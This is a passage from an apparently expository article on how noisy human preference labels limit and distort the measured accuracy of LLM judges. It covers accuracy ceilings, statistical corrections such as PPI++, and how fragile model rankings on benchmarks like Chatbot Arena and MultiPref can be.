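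The choice of pairs affects both a judge's score and how often people agree. The number of pairs per prompt also affects the score. A prompt with five replies yields ten pairs and a prompt with two yields one, so the first has ten times as much influence if researchers pool all the pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by calculating accuracy for each prompt and then averaging over prompts. It also reports Spearman's correlation and a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties, so readers can check whether the measures give consistent results.

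MM-Eval apparently gave half a point for ties or unusable verdicts, since GPT-3.5's score of 76.72% on the 58 German pairs works out to 44.5 pairs. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025), which also tests judges on MM-Eval, instructs the judge to choose either A or B. This removes ties, but a judge that rates two replies equally has to guess.

The results from Son and colleagues show how differently the same judges can perform when the answer key comes from a ranking and when it comes from a calculation:

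| Judge | OpenAssistant pairs | Maths solutions |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.8% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4 | 72.4% | 83.5% |

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 25 points at picking the correct solution to a maths problem, but by less than 2 points on OpenAssistant's pairs. The merged ranks don't show whether GPT-4 is no better than GPT-3.5 at predicting what volunteers like, or whether it judged the replies better in a way the answer key couldn't measure, for example because many of the pairs were near-ties.

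Some results by language are based on very few pairs. In Chinese, for example, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 by 90% to 83%, a difference of three pairs out of 41.

*ELSPR* (2025) tests judges on about 650 questions from several collections, including OpenAssistant, but doesn't use OpenAssistant's rankings. It compares the judges' choices with the majority choices from AlpacaEval, a separate benchmark in which four people compared two replies to each question. These labels also don't show how large the majority was, but the four individual choices exist, so a researcher could separate the unanimous pairs from the divided ones.

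Newer preference datasets keep more of this information. According to a comparison in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), HelpSteer2-Preference records how strongly annotators preferred a reply, and HelpSteer3-Preference, with 40,476 pairs in 14 languages, also records ties.

### Using the number of votes

Forum votes also preserve the margins between answers. For *HumanRankEval*, Gritta, Lampouras and Iacobacci (2024) collected 7,000 questions from the question-and-answer forums Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange, with four answers each. Every answer had at least 5 votes and every question at least 40, compared with three rankings for a set of OpenAssistant replies. When two answers had the same number of votes, they kept only the first, which removed exact ties but not near-ties.

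HumanRankEval measures the probability a language model assigns to the text of each answer, adjusted for length, and compares these probabilities with the votes. It therefore tests whether the model's own writing tendencies match people's preferences, which is a different skill from giving a verdict on answers.

Its way of scoring would work for judges too. Gritta and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, instead of Spearman's, which uses only ranks. Take four answers with 100, 98, 20 and 5 votes, and a model whose scores equal the votes except that it swaps two of them:

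| Swapped answers | Spearman's correlation | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 and 98 votes | 0.80 | 0.9995 |
| 98 and 20 votes | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Scoring by rank alone penalizes confusing two equally popular answers as much as confusing a popular answer with an unpopular one, while scoring by vote count barely penalizes the first mistake.

Pearson's correlation still loses the overall size of the margins, since it depends only on the relative gaps between answers to the same question. Votes of 30, 29, 28 and 27 count the same as votes of 125, 85, 45 and 5. A question on which people were almost evenly split therefore has as much influence as one with a clear favourite.

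Gritta and colleagues' ranking of chat models correlated with Chatbot Arena's at 0.96 when they used vote counts and 0.85 when they used ranks. This suggests that the vote margins contain useful information. But they cite the higher figure as a reason for choosing Pearson's correlation, so it isn't an independent test of that choice.

More votes don't remove the biases of a forum. Early answers have an advantage, as early comments do on Reddit, and Gritta and colleagues list no filter that corrects for this. They tried to choose topics where they expected people to agree, such as programming and physics, so the method might work less well for travel advice or poetry. They also warn that votes combine helpfulness, correctness and other qualities, and that nobody can establish the "ground truth" of preferences as exactly as that of a knowledge test.

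### Why researchers use the rankings anyway

A researcher who needs human labels can download OpenAssistant's instead of recruiting annotators. The majority's choice is also the sensible one if a single winner is required. In the egg example, two of the three rankers preferred A, so an answer key with B as the correct reply would have matched only one ranker's preference.

The saving is largest for training data, which needs thousands of labels. It is a weaker justification when the test set is small. MT-Bench's labelers earned about a dollar per question. At that rate, three new opinions on each of MM-Eval's 444 pairs would cost about $1,300, though finding annotators for seven languages would add to that.

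Anyone can also rerun the test on the same files and get the same answer key. The usual substitute for human labels, a stronger model's verdicts, doesn't guarantee this, because a company can change or withdraw the model at any time. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* used GPT-4's verdicts for replies that no human had ranked. However, public files can end up in a judge's training data, which can raise its score without making it a better judge.

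Language coverage is perhaps the best argument for using OpenAssistant's rankings. Son and colleagues object to machine-translating English benchmarks because a clumsy translation can make the preferred reply worse and so invalidate its label. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote and ranked replies in their own languages. But only seven of the dataset's 35 languages had the 40 usable pairs that Son and colleagues required, and none of the seven was a language with few resources online, such as Swahili or Basque.

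## How high can a judge score when some labels are wrong?

If 20% of a benchmark's labels mark the worse reply as better, even a perfect judge, one that always picks the better reply, will match only 80% of the labels. Some of a weaker judge's mistakes will count as correct, because when the judge and the label are both wrong about a pair, they agree.

A judge that is right 90% of the time would do as follows on 100 pairs:

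| | Label is right | Label is wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Judge is right** | 72 (match) | 18 (no match) |
| **Judge is wrong** | 8 (no match) | 2 (match) |

It matches 72 + 2 = 74 labels. If *a* is the judge's true accuracy and *e* is the share of wrong labels, then:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

This assumes that every pair has one better reply, that the error rate is the same for all pairs, and that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. All three assumptions can fail.

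The formula can also be written as e + a(1 − 2e), which shows how wrong labels shrink the differences between judges' scores. With 20% wrong labels, 1 − 2e is 0.6, so a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 6. A judge that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 68%. If half the labels are wrong, every judge's expected score is 50%.

Solving for *a* gives the true accuracy:

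a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

For the judge above, the estimated accuracy is (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.90, or 90%. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed error rate. It would be 84% if 15% of the labels were wrong, and 98% if 25% were wrong.

The ceiling is an average, so a judge can score above it by chance. On a set as small as MM-Eval's 41 Chinese pairs, if each label had a 20% chance of being wrong, a perfect judge would typically score about 6 points above or below 80%.

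### Estimating the error rate from agreement

Nobody has a list of the wrong labels, but agreement between annotators gives a clue to their number. Two equally reliable annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement *g* is:

g = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving this for *e* gives e = (1 − √(2g − 1)) / 2. The table applies this formula to three agreement rates reported earlier. The last column uses the error rate of a majority vote of three annotators, which is 3e² − 2e³ if they err independently.

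| Agreement | Where it comes from | Error rate of one annotator | Ceiling with one annotator's labels | Ceiling with a majority of three |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 63% | HH-RLHF | 25% | 75% | 85% |
| 73% | InstructGPT, summaries | 16% | 84% | 93% |
| 81% | MT-Bench, first part | 11% | 89% | 97% |

The HH-RLHF row is the least certain, because its 63% is the agreement rate between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, and the two groups were probably not equally reliable. If the researchers were wrong only 10% of the time, the crowdworkers would have to be wrong 34% of the time to produce the same agreement, and the ceiling would be 66%.

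Chew and colleagues mention a 1979 method that estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. It needs each annotator's individual labels, which OpenAssistant did not publish.

The summarisation project provides a rough check on the assumption of independent errors. If errors were independent, replacing one labeler's choice with a majority of three should have raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to about 78%. It rose to 77%, which is close, but the test can't detect mistakes that the labelers and the researchers both made.

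### Why human agreement is not the ceiling

The ceiling is higher than the rate at which annotators agree, though many researchers treat the two as the same. Two annotators can disagree because either one made a mistake, but a perfect judge makes none, so it loses points only where the label is wrong. Lambert and colleagues wrote in the first RewardBench paper that older preference test sets, such as HH-RLHF and the summaries, have accuracy ceilings of 60% to 70% because annotators disagree. By the formula, the ceilings are nearer 75% for HH-RLHF and 84% for the summaries.

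Several reward models in the same paper averaged about 75% on four older test sets. This average doesn't establish how high a judge can score when some labels are wrong, because it includes a small set of honesty and harmlessness items with different labels, and some high-scoring models had trained on data from the same collections.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the idea with simulated annotators. Each item had its own probability of being labeled "yes", and two annotators each labeled it at random with that probability. The researchers trained a simple model on 1,000 of these noisy labels and tested it on 100 new items. On F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, the annotators scored 0.58 against each other and the model scored 0.67 against them. The model had learned to give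 the more likely answer every time, while the annotators sometimes gave the less likely one.

The model kept its advantage in many variations, including some in which the annotators had different thresholds for saying "yes". It lost the advantage when the annotators relied heavily on information the model didn't have. Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems, described in six papers, that had outperformed human agreement.

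The mistake can waste money. A 2015 paper justified a new word-similarity benchmark partly by arguing that programs had already reached the "ceiling" on older ones. If programs could still have improved on the older benchmarks, some of the money spent on new annotations was unnecessary.

If each label comes from one annotator and all errors are independent, a judge will score above the human agreement rate exactly when it is more accurate than a typical annotator working alone. Such a judge isn't necessarily superhuman, because a typical annotator may not be very accurate. Some crowdworkers, for example, had under three minutes to find errors in two replies.

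Consensus labels make it even easier for a judge to exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other. If annotators are each right 84% of the time, two of them agree 73% of the time. A judge with the same 84% accuracy would match the majority vote of three annotators about 79% of the time. It would appear to beat people by 6 points, even though it is only as accurate as a single annotator.

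Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, propose a stricter test. They assume that annotators are equally accurate and that one being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. If *a* is now the accuracy of each annotator, two annotators are both right at least *a*² of the time. They agree at least that often, so their accuracy is at most the square root of their agreement rate, or 85% for an agreement of 73%. Xu and colleagues call a model superhuman, meaning better than the average annotator, only if it matches the consensus labels more often than this. They concluded that some sentiment classifiers and some programs that judge whether one sentence follows from another had probably passed.

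Unlike the formula for *g*, this limit on the annotators' accuracy still holds when they tend to make the same mistakes. But it is only an upper limit, so annotators who agree 73% of the time could be right much less often than 85%.

### What a 58% match implies for OpenAssistant

The eye-tracking participants matched OpenAssistant's stored label in 58% of trials. To get from there to a ceiling, assume that the label is a majority vote of three volunteers, that participants and volunteers are equally accurate, and that everyone errs independently. An individual error rate of one third then fits almost exactly:

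- A majority of three is wrong 7/27 of the time, or about 26%.
- A participant and the label are both right in 2/3 × 20/27 = 40/81 of trials.
- They are both wrong in 1/3 × 7/27 = 7/81 of trials.
- They therefore match in 47/81 of trials, which is 58%.

A perfect judge would score about 74% against such labels, and a judge's lead over another would shrink by about half. But the result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

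| Assumption | Ceiling |
|---|---:|
| As above | 74% |
| The true match rate is 50%, the bottom of the confidence interval | 50% |
| The true match rate is 66%, the top of the interval | 83% |
| Participants were right 80% of the time | 63% |
| Participants were right 60% of the time | 90% |

If the participants were careful, most of the mismatches must come from wrong labels. A judge's maximum score could also be lower on the whole dataset than on this sample, because Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used only the most contrasting replies, and labels for closer pairs may contain more errors.

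Judges' scores suggest that the 74% is too low, at least for some of the data. GPT-4o mini scored 74.5% on the OpenAssistant pairs in MM-Eval. If 26% of the labels were wrong, the formula would put its true accuracy at 101%. Chance could explain a result slightly over 100%, but the formula also gives GPT-3.5 Turbo an accuracy of 93%, even though that model identified the correct maths solution only 58% of the time. MM-Eval's samples were chosen for their apparent high quality, so fewer of those labels may be wrong. The judges may also share some of the volunteers' preferences, good and bad.

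Anyone with the participants' individual choices could check whether their errors are independent. If the errors are independent and a third of choices are wrong, three participants who judge the same pair will all agree about a third of the time, and their shared choice will match the stored label in 69% of those cases. A match rate near 58% would mean that the participants agree for reasons other than accuracy, or that they and the volunteers want different things.

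### When people want different things

The formulas so far assume that one reply in each pair is better. For a gift suggestion or a travel blog post, there may only be a more popular reply and a less popular one. The best a judge can then do is to pick the more popular reply each time, and its expected score against one randomly chosen person's vote is the average size of the majority. In an invented set of ten pairs:

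| Number of pairs | Share of people who prefer the more popular reply | Best score against one vote | Best score against a majority of three |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 97% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **All 10** | **72%** | **72%** | **77%** |

Nobody in this example has made a mistake, so correcting the labels can't raise the ceiling of 72%. Asking more people can raise it, because the consensus label will more often match the more popular reply. But even with thousands of votes, the labels on the three evenly split pairs would still be random, so the ceiling would stop at 85%.

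*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the case in which every label has a 60% chance of being the expected one, and calculates an expected accuracy of about 60% for both people and machines. That is right for a judge who always gives the more likely answer. A judge who gives it only 60% of the time, like the rest of the population, would match another voter just 52% of the time. On 100 items, a judge with 60% expected accuracy would have a 97% chance of scoring between 50% and 70%, and a score above 80% would be almost impossible. A small set of divisive questions therefore can't separate a good judge from a mediocre one.

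Two people drawn at random would agree on 65% of the ten invented pairs. From that rate, the earlier formula would give an error rate of 22% and a ceiling of 78%, but the real ceiling is 72%. The formula overestimates the ceiling whenever some pairs divide people more than others, because the many agreements on easy pairs obscure the uncertainty about the rest.

### Errors that cluster on hard pairs

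In real data, annotators are also more likely to mislabel some pairs than others. Almost everyone can see that two minutes is too short to boil an egg, but few annotators will notice a mistake in a proof about modular arithmetic.

Suppose 80% of a benchmark's pairs are easy, with 5% of their labels wrong, and 20% are hard, with half their labels wrong. The overall error rate is 14%, so a perfect judge would score 86%. Two annotators would agree 82% of the time, so the formula would predict a ceiling of 90%.

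A single error rate is even more misleading when judges differ mainly on the hard pairs. Two judges are each right on 95% of the easy pairs, but one is right on 90% of the hard pairs and the other on 60%:

| | Stronger judge | Weaker judge | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True accuracy | 94% | 88% | 6 points |
| Score predicted from an error rate of 14% | 82% | 77% | 4 points |
| Expected score with the actual errors | 82% | 82% | None |

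The labels on the hard pairs are no better than coin flips, so the stronger judge's skill on those pairs does not raise its score. Its score matches the prediction by luck, while the weaker judge scores 5 points higher than predicted. Applying the correction with a rate of 14% would give both judges an accuracy of about 95%.

This is a serious problem for tests of capable judges. They rarely fail on easy pairs, so the differences that matter between them are on hard pairs, where annotators are least reliable.

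### When the judge makes the annotators' mistakes

A judge can also score higher than it deserves. Take 100 pairs with 20 wrong labels and a judge that also makes 20 mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge scores 68%. But suppose that the annotators and the judge both fall for confident falsehoods, so that 15 of the mistakes are the same:

| | Label is right | Label is wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
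| **Judge is right** | 75 (match) | 5 (no match) |
| **Judge is wrong** | 5 (no match) | 15 (match) |

The judge now scores 90%, although it is right only 80% of the time. A perfect judge would score 80%. If developers taught this judge to recognise the 15 falsehoods, its true accuracy would rise to 95% but its score would fall to 75%.

The general formula needs one more number, *s*, the share of pairs on which the judge and the label are both wrong:

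measured accuracy = a − e + 2s

The score is higher than the true accuracy whenever *s* is more than half of *e*, meaning that the judge agrees with more than half of the annotators' wrong labels. Xu and colleagues covered the opposite case. They proved that a model's agreement with consensus labels is a lower bound on its accuracy if the model is usually right where the label is wrong.

Applying the simple correction to the judge in the table would make the estimate of its accuracy worse. With a label error rate of 20%, the correction turns the score of 90% into an accuracy of 117%, which a researcher would at least recognize as impossible. If the judge and the annotators shared 8 mistakes instead of 15, the score would be 76% and the "corrected" accuracy 93%, which is wrong but believable.

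For this reason, *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) separates agreement with the truth from agreement with a human reference, and warns that higher agreement with the reference may not be a real improvement.

Some evidence suggests that judges agree more with one group of annotators than another. Each pair in MultiPref has labels from two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, had three open-weight models judge a sample of these pairs and compared their verdicts with each group's majority choice. All three models agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points.

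Noisier expert labels could produce the same pattern without any shared mistakes. If so, the basic formula implies that the gap between the two scores should be wider for more accurate judges, because noise lowers their scores more. Jha found the reverse, with the widest gap for the judge that most often changed its verdict when the replies swapped places and the narrowest for the most consistent judge. Jha therefore withdrew noise as the explanation. The pattern could also arise if developers trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha had no information about the models' training data.

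Three judges are too few to rule out noise, especially since two of them were almost equally consistent. The gaps also come only from pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Across all pairs, the gaps were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and for two of the judges the confidence interval reached zero. The crowdworkers were also not necessarily wrong where they differed from the experts. The result is reason to suspect shared mistakes, but checking the facts in the disputed replies would be a better test.

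### Correcting scores with a small trusted sample

A small set of careful labels can reveal errors that a large set of quick ones can't. Suppose that researchers have 10,000 pairs with crowd labels and randomly choose 200 for experts to examine, with time to look things up. They find that:

- the judge matches the experts on 82% of the 200 pairs
- it matches the crowd on 71% of the same 200 pairs
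- it matches the crowd on 68% of all 10,000 pairs.

The simplest estimate of the judge's accuracy is 82%. However, the judge did 3 points better against the crowd on these 200 pairs than it did overall, so the sample was probably a little easy. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this difference to adjust the estimate:

estimate = trusted score + λ × (crowd score on all pairs − crowd score on the sample)

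The weight λ determines how much the estimate relies on the crowd labels. A later version, PPI++, chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. If 20% of the crowd labels are wrong and the judge is right about 80% of the time, that weight is about 0.44, and the estimate is 82 + 0.44 × (68 − 71) = 80.7%.

This method works even if the judge's errors aren't independent of the crowd's. If both accept the same false claims, the judge's score on the trusted sample will drop, and so will the estimate. The sample must be random, because having experts check only the disputed pairs would make the judge look worse than it is.

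The crowd labels add disappointingly little. With 200 trusted labels alone, the 95% confidence interval extends about 5.5 points either way. Adding 10,000 crowd labels with a 20% error rate reduces this to 4.8 points, about as much as 70 more trusted labels would. If only 5% of the crowd labels were wrong, they would narrow the interval about as much as 500 more trusted labels.

Collecting more crowd labels would hardly help. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this limit for training language models. If the correction removes all bias, the number of human labels sets a minimum for the random error, and extra machine-made labels can't lower that minimum except in a special case of perfect correlation. The paper's own method accepts some bias to reduce random error. That can be worthwhile in training, but it is harder to justify in a benchmark, which is meant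 to measure how biased the judge is.

### Correcting a judge's verdicts on other models

Most recent work applies these corrections in the opposite direction. It treats the human labels as the truth and uses them to correct a judge's verdicts about other models. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a judge accepts 90% of the correct replies and rejects 70% of the incorrect ones. If half of a chatbot's replies are correct, the judge will accept 45% + 15% = 60%. The paper recovers the true share with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

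true share = (share accepted + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%

This is the earlier correction with a separate error rate for each kind of reply. When the two rates are equal, the denominator is again 1 − 2e.

The paper tested the method on Chatbot Arena by estimating how often people preferred each of six models to its opponents. It used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes to measure the judge's errors. The correction removed most of the judge's bias, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the win rate from human votes at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

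With so much uncertainty, it may be better to leave out the judge. In the example above, estimating the share of correct replies directly from 200 human labels would give an interval about 14 points wide. Using the same labels to correct the judge would give an interval about 18 points wide, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. The paper calculates that when the true share is 50%, a judge must match people about 85% of the time to be worth using, and this is the best case for a judge whose two error rates are equal. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met this threshold, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

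Noisy human labels can make that threshold unreachable. By the earlier estimate, a perfect judge would agree with one InstructGPT contractor only 84% of the time. PPI++ tolerates weak judges better because it gives them little weight and relies on the human labels instead.

Two other papers start from the judge's error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small labelled sample to build a statistical test that limits the risk of a false positive. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version that allows the error rates to differ between groups of replies, which addresses errors that cluster on hard items.

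### How a correction can go wrong

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that researchers can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model, even if one model gives far more correct replies than another, provided that the error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference doesn't have this advantage, because it needs trusted labels for replies that are representative of those under test.

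*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. The judge, Mistral Large, had different error rates for the two models and was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% confidence interval |
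|---|---:|---:|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates more than doubled the error in an already wrong result, and the interval ruled out a lead for Gemma. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the right model but overestimated its lead.

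The cause is the denominator, which Fiedler calls *J*. It is the sum of the judge's two success rates minus 1, so a judge that guesses has a *J* of 0. For Gemma's answers, *J* was only 0.09, and dividing by 0.09 turns an error of 1 point into an error of about 11. Fiedler recommends publishing *J* and its confidence interval for each model, and making weaker claims when *J* is low or differs between models.

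Suppose researchers estimate that 26% of OpenAssistant's labels are wrong and use that rate to correct every judge's score. Judges that share the volunteers' mistakes will get too much credit, and judges that avoid those mistakes may get too little. Researchers can avoid this by having every judge rate the same 200 expert-labelled pairs, which takes no more expert time than testing one judge.

Fiedler had an answer key, but for helpfulness someone has to produce the trusted labels. Experts are the obvious choice, but in MultiPref the two experts who labelled the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, with ties as a possible answer. With prediction-powered inference, we would treat their labels as the truth and estimate how often a judge agrees with them.

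## Can noisy labels change which judge or model comes out ahead?

Random label errors bring two judges' scores closer together, but on average the better judge still comes out ahead. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves this for any two programs that choose between two answers, as a judge does with a pair of replies. If the label errors are unrelated to the judges' mistakes, the expected gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e, the factor from the previous section. With 25% wrong labels, a true gap of 5 points shrinks to an expected 2.5.

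A smaller gap takes more pairs to detect. Suppose one judge is right on 85% of pairs and another on 80%, with independent mistakes. They disagree on 29 of every 100 pairs, and only those pairs can separate them. With perfect labels, the better judge wins 17 of the 29 and loses 12. With 25% wrong labels, it wins 15.75 and loses 13.25 on average. Chance affects the result about as much as before, but the lead is half as large, so the test needs roughly four times as many pairs:

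| | Perfect labels | 25% wrong labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected lead | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| Pairs needed for a 95% chance that the better judge scores higher | 330 | 1,290 |
| Chance that the better judge scores higher on 444 pairs | 97% | 83% |

The last row uses the size of MM-Eval's OpenAssistant section.

### When the labels favour the weaker judge

The expected order can reverse if the labels are less reliable on the pairs that only the better judge gets right. Say the 17 pairs in the example include many fluent but false answers, so only 60% of their labels are right, compared with 80% on the other 12. The better judge then matches 12.6 of the 29 labels on average (17 × 0.6 + 12 × 0.2), and the weaker judge matches 16.4, a lead of 3.8 points. A larger test would make this wrong result more certain.

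A few label errors can change which judge comes out ahead. In this example, only about 9 labels in 100 are wrong if the judges' other 71 pairs are labeled correctly, whereas 25 random errors in 100 didn't change the expected order. We therefore can't tell from an overall error rate whether a ranking of judges is reliable.

Dorner and Hardt mention that this could happen if the weaker program was trained on part of the test set and learned the errors in its labels. A judge trained on other labels from the same annotator pool could gain a similar advantage.

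### One label or three?

OpenAssistant merged three rankings to get a more reliable label. Dorner and Hardt show that if the goal is only to find the better of two judges, labeling more pairs once each is usually a better use of the same effort.

If a budget covers 1,200 labels, each with a 25% chance of being wrong, they can be spread over 1,200 pairs or used to label 400 pairs three times each. With one label per pair, a 5-point gap between two judges shrinks to 2.5 points, and the better judge would score higher about 94% of the time. With three labels per pair, the majority vote is wrong only 16% of the time and the gap shrinks only to 3.4 points, but because there are fewer pairs, the better judge would score higher about 89% of the time.

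Dorner and Hardt prove the result for large budgets, and it held in nearly five billion combinations of settings that they checked numerically. It doesn't apply when extra pairs are expensive, and in OpenAssistant people also had to write the replies. It can also fail when the labels favour the weaker judge, since extra votes may then correct the bias. Researchers who want to measure a judge's exact accuracy, not just its rank, still need reliable labels.

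A single label per item can't show how much people disagree, either. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the fewest total ratings that would make evaluations reliable while accounting for disagreement. On every dataset they tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one metric, but the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten per item.

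### Two annotator pools, one ranking

In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of the 10,461 comparisons between six models, which allows a direct test of whether the choice of annotators changes a ranking. Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other.

On 9.2% of these, the experts and the crowdworkers named opposite winners. Counting ties, their verdicts differed on 23.6%. Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Similarly, MT-Bench's creators and the experts they recruited named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons, but the ranking of six models did not change.

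The 9.2% could arise even if experts and crowdworkers want the same things. If all four annotators came from one pool and each independently erred 18% of the time, two unanimous pairs would contradict each other about as often. Shuffling annotators between the two pools would show how much of the 9.2% is due to expertise, but Jha doesn't report such a test.

The reversal rate also depends on how ties within a pool are broken. Over all 10,461 comparisons, it ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% across five tie-breaking rules. Four of the rules left the model ranking unchanged, but the fifth, which Jha calls hypothetical, changed the rank of four of the six models.

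A ranking of models can stay the same even when many labels are reversed, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose model A beats model B in 550 of 1,000 comparisons. If a new annotator pool reverses 50 of A's wins and 50 of its losses, A still wins 550. But 100 labels have changed, so a judge that matched every old label would match only 90% of the new ones.

The cancellation in MultiPref was incomplete. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points. The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and Jha estimates that the closest pair had a 38% chance of swapping places.

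Jha then calculated what would happen with more models spread over the same range of win rates. With ten models, each neighbouring pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping, so all nine pairs would keep their order only 14% of the time. The last column below repeats the calculation with shifts half as large:

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance of at least one displacement | With half the shift |
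|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% | Under 1% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% | 34% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% | 98% |

These estimates assume that the models are evenly spaced and that the shifts are independent and roughly follow a bell curve. The size of the shifts comes from only six models. Jha also resampled the real comparisons and found a displacement 28% of the time. The match with the first row is probably a coincidence, because that row assumes evenly spaced models, and the same method gives the closest pair in the real ranking a 38% chance of swapping on its own.

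The figure for ten models is therefore uncertain, while the figure for twenty would hold even if the estimated shift were far off. However, a displacement can be trivial, since the 17th and 18th models swapping places counts as one.

### How few votes can decide first place

The top of a leaderboard can depend on even fewer labels. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of the 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview past GPT-4-0125-preview into first place.

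Both votes recorded surprising losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley-Terry formula gives surprising results a lot of influence. If it predicts that a model will win 95% of its comparisons with a weak opponent, a win pulls the model's score up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so one loss cancels 19 wins.

Huang and colleagues deliberately chose the most damaging votes, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Their results for other rankings help to interpret the finding:

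| Ranking | Source of the results | Results removed to change the leader |
|---|---|---:|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 |
| NBA basketball | Games | 17 of 109,892 |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 |
| MT-Bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 |

A fragile ranking isn't evidence of bad labels, because fragility can simply mean that the top two are almost tied. The NBA ranking is also fragile, even though nobody disputes who won each game. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-Bench's robustness to its expert annotators and carefully designed questions. Another possible reason is that it compares only six models, whose abilities differ widely.

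Replacing people with a judge can change a ranking more than removing a few votes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* compared five judges' rankings of nine systems with the ranking from human votes, using 4,000 comparisons. Two judges ordered only 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from people, two others 6, and the fifth 15. A majority vote of all five did worse than the best single judges.

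Even these results can't show whether a judge is biased towards particular systems. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* found that, for every judge, a simulation that placed disagreements at random could produce a similar ranking. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2025), in *JuStRank*, argue that tests on individual replies also miss this bias, because they ignore which system wrote each reply. A judge with high pairwise accuracy could still rank one system too high if most of its errors favoured that system. Small biases matter most when the systems are close, and *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* found that automatic rankings get sharply worse when the models perform similarly.

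### Close pairs and contested items

Pairwise accuracy weights every pair equally, but some mistakes distort a ranking much more than others. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain this with the Bradley-Terry formula. The training penalties for the two possible votes on a pair differ by exactly the gap between the replies' scores. Reversing a verdict therefore barely changes the penalty when the replies are almost equal, while a reversed verdict on very different replies is strong evidence of an error.

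Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges whose errors fell on very different items produced much worse rankings than those whose errors were evenly spread.

They also had six models compare texts from two educational collections, showing each pair in both orders. On one collection, the small model Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders only 22% of the time, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. But its ranking correlated with the human ranking almost as well (0.68 against 0.69). Across both collections, consistency on very different texts predicted the quality of a judge's ranking well (a correlation of 0.90), while consistency on similar texts did not (0.25). There were only 12 results, and the texts were not chatbot replies.

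Close pairs can also make a worse judge win. Imagine 60 pairs with a clearly better reply and 40 near-ties on which 70% of the labels favour the longer reply:

| | Clear pairs matched | Near-ties matched | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge that favours long replies | 50 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 78% |
| Judge that favours short replies | 57 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 69% |

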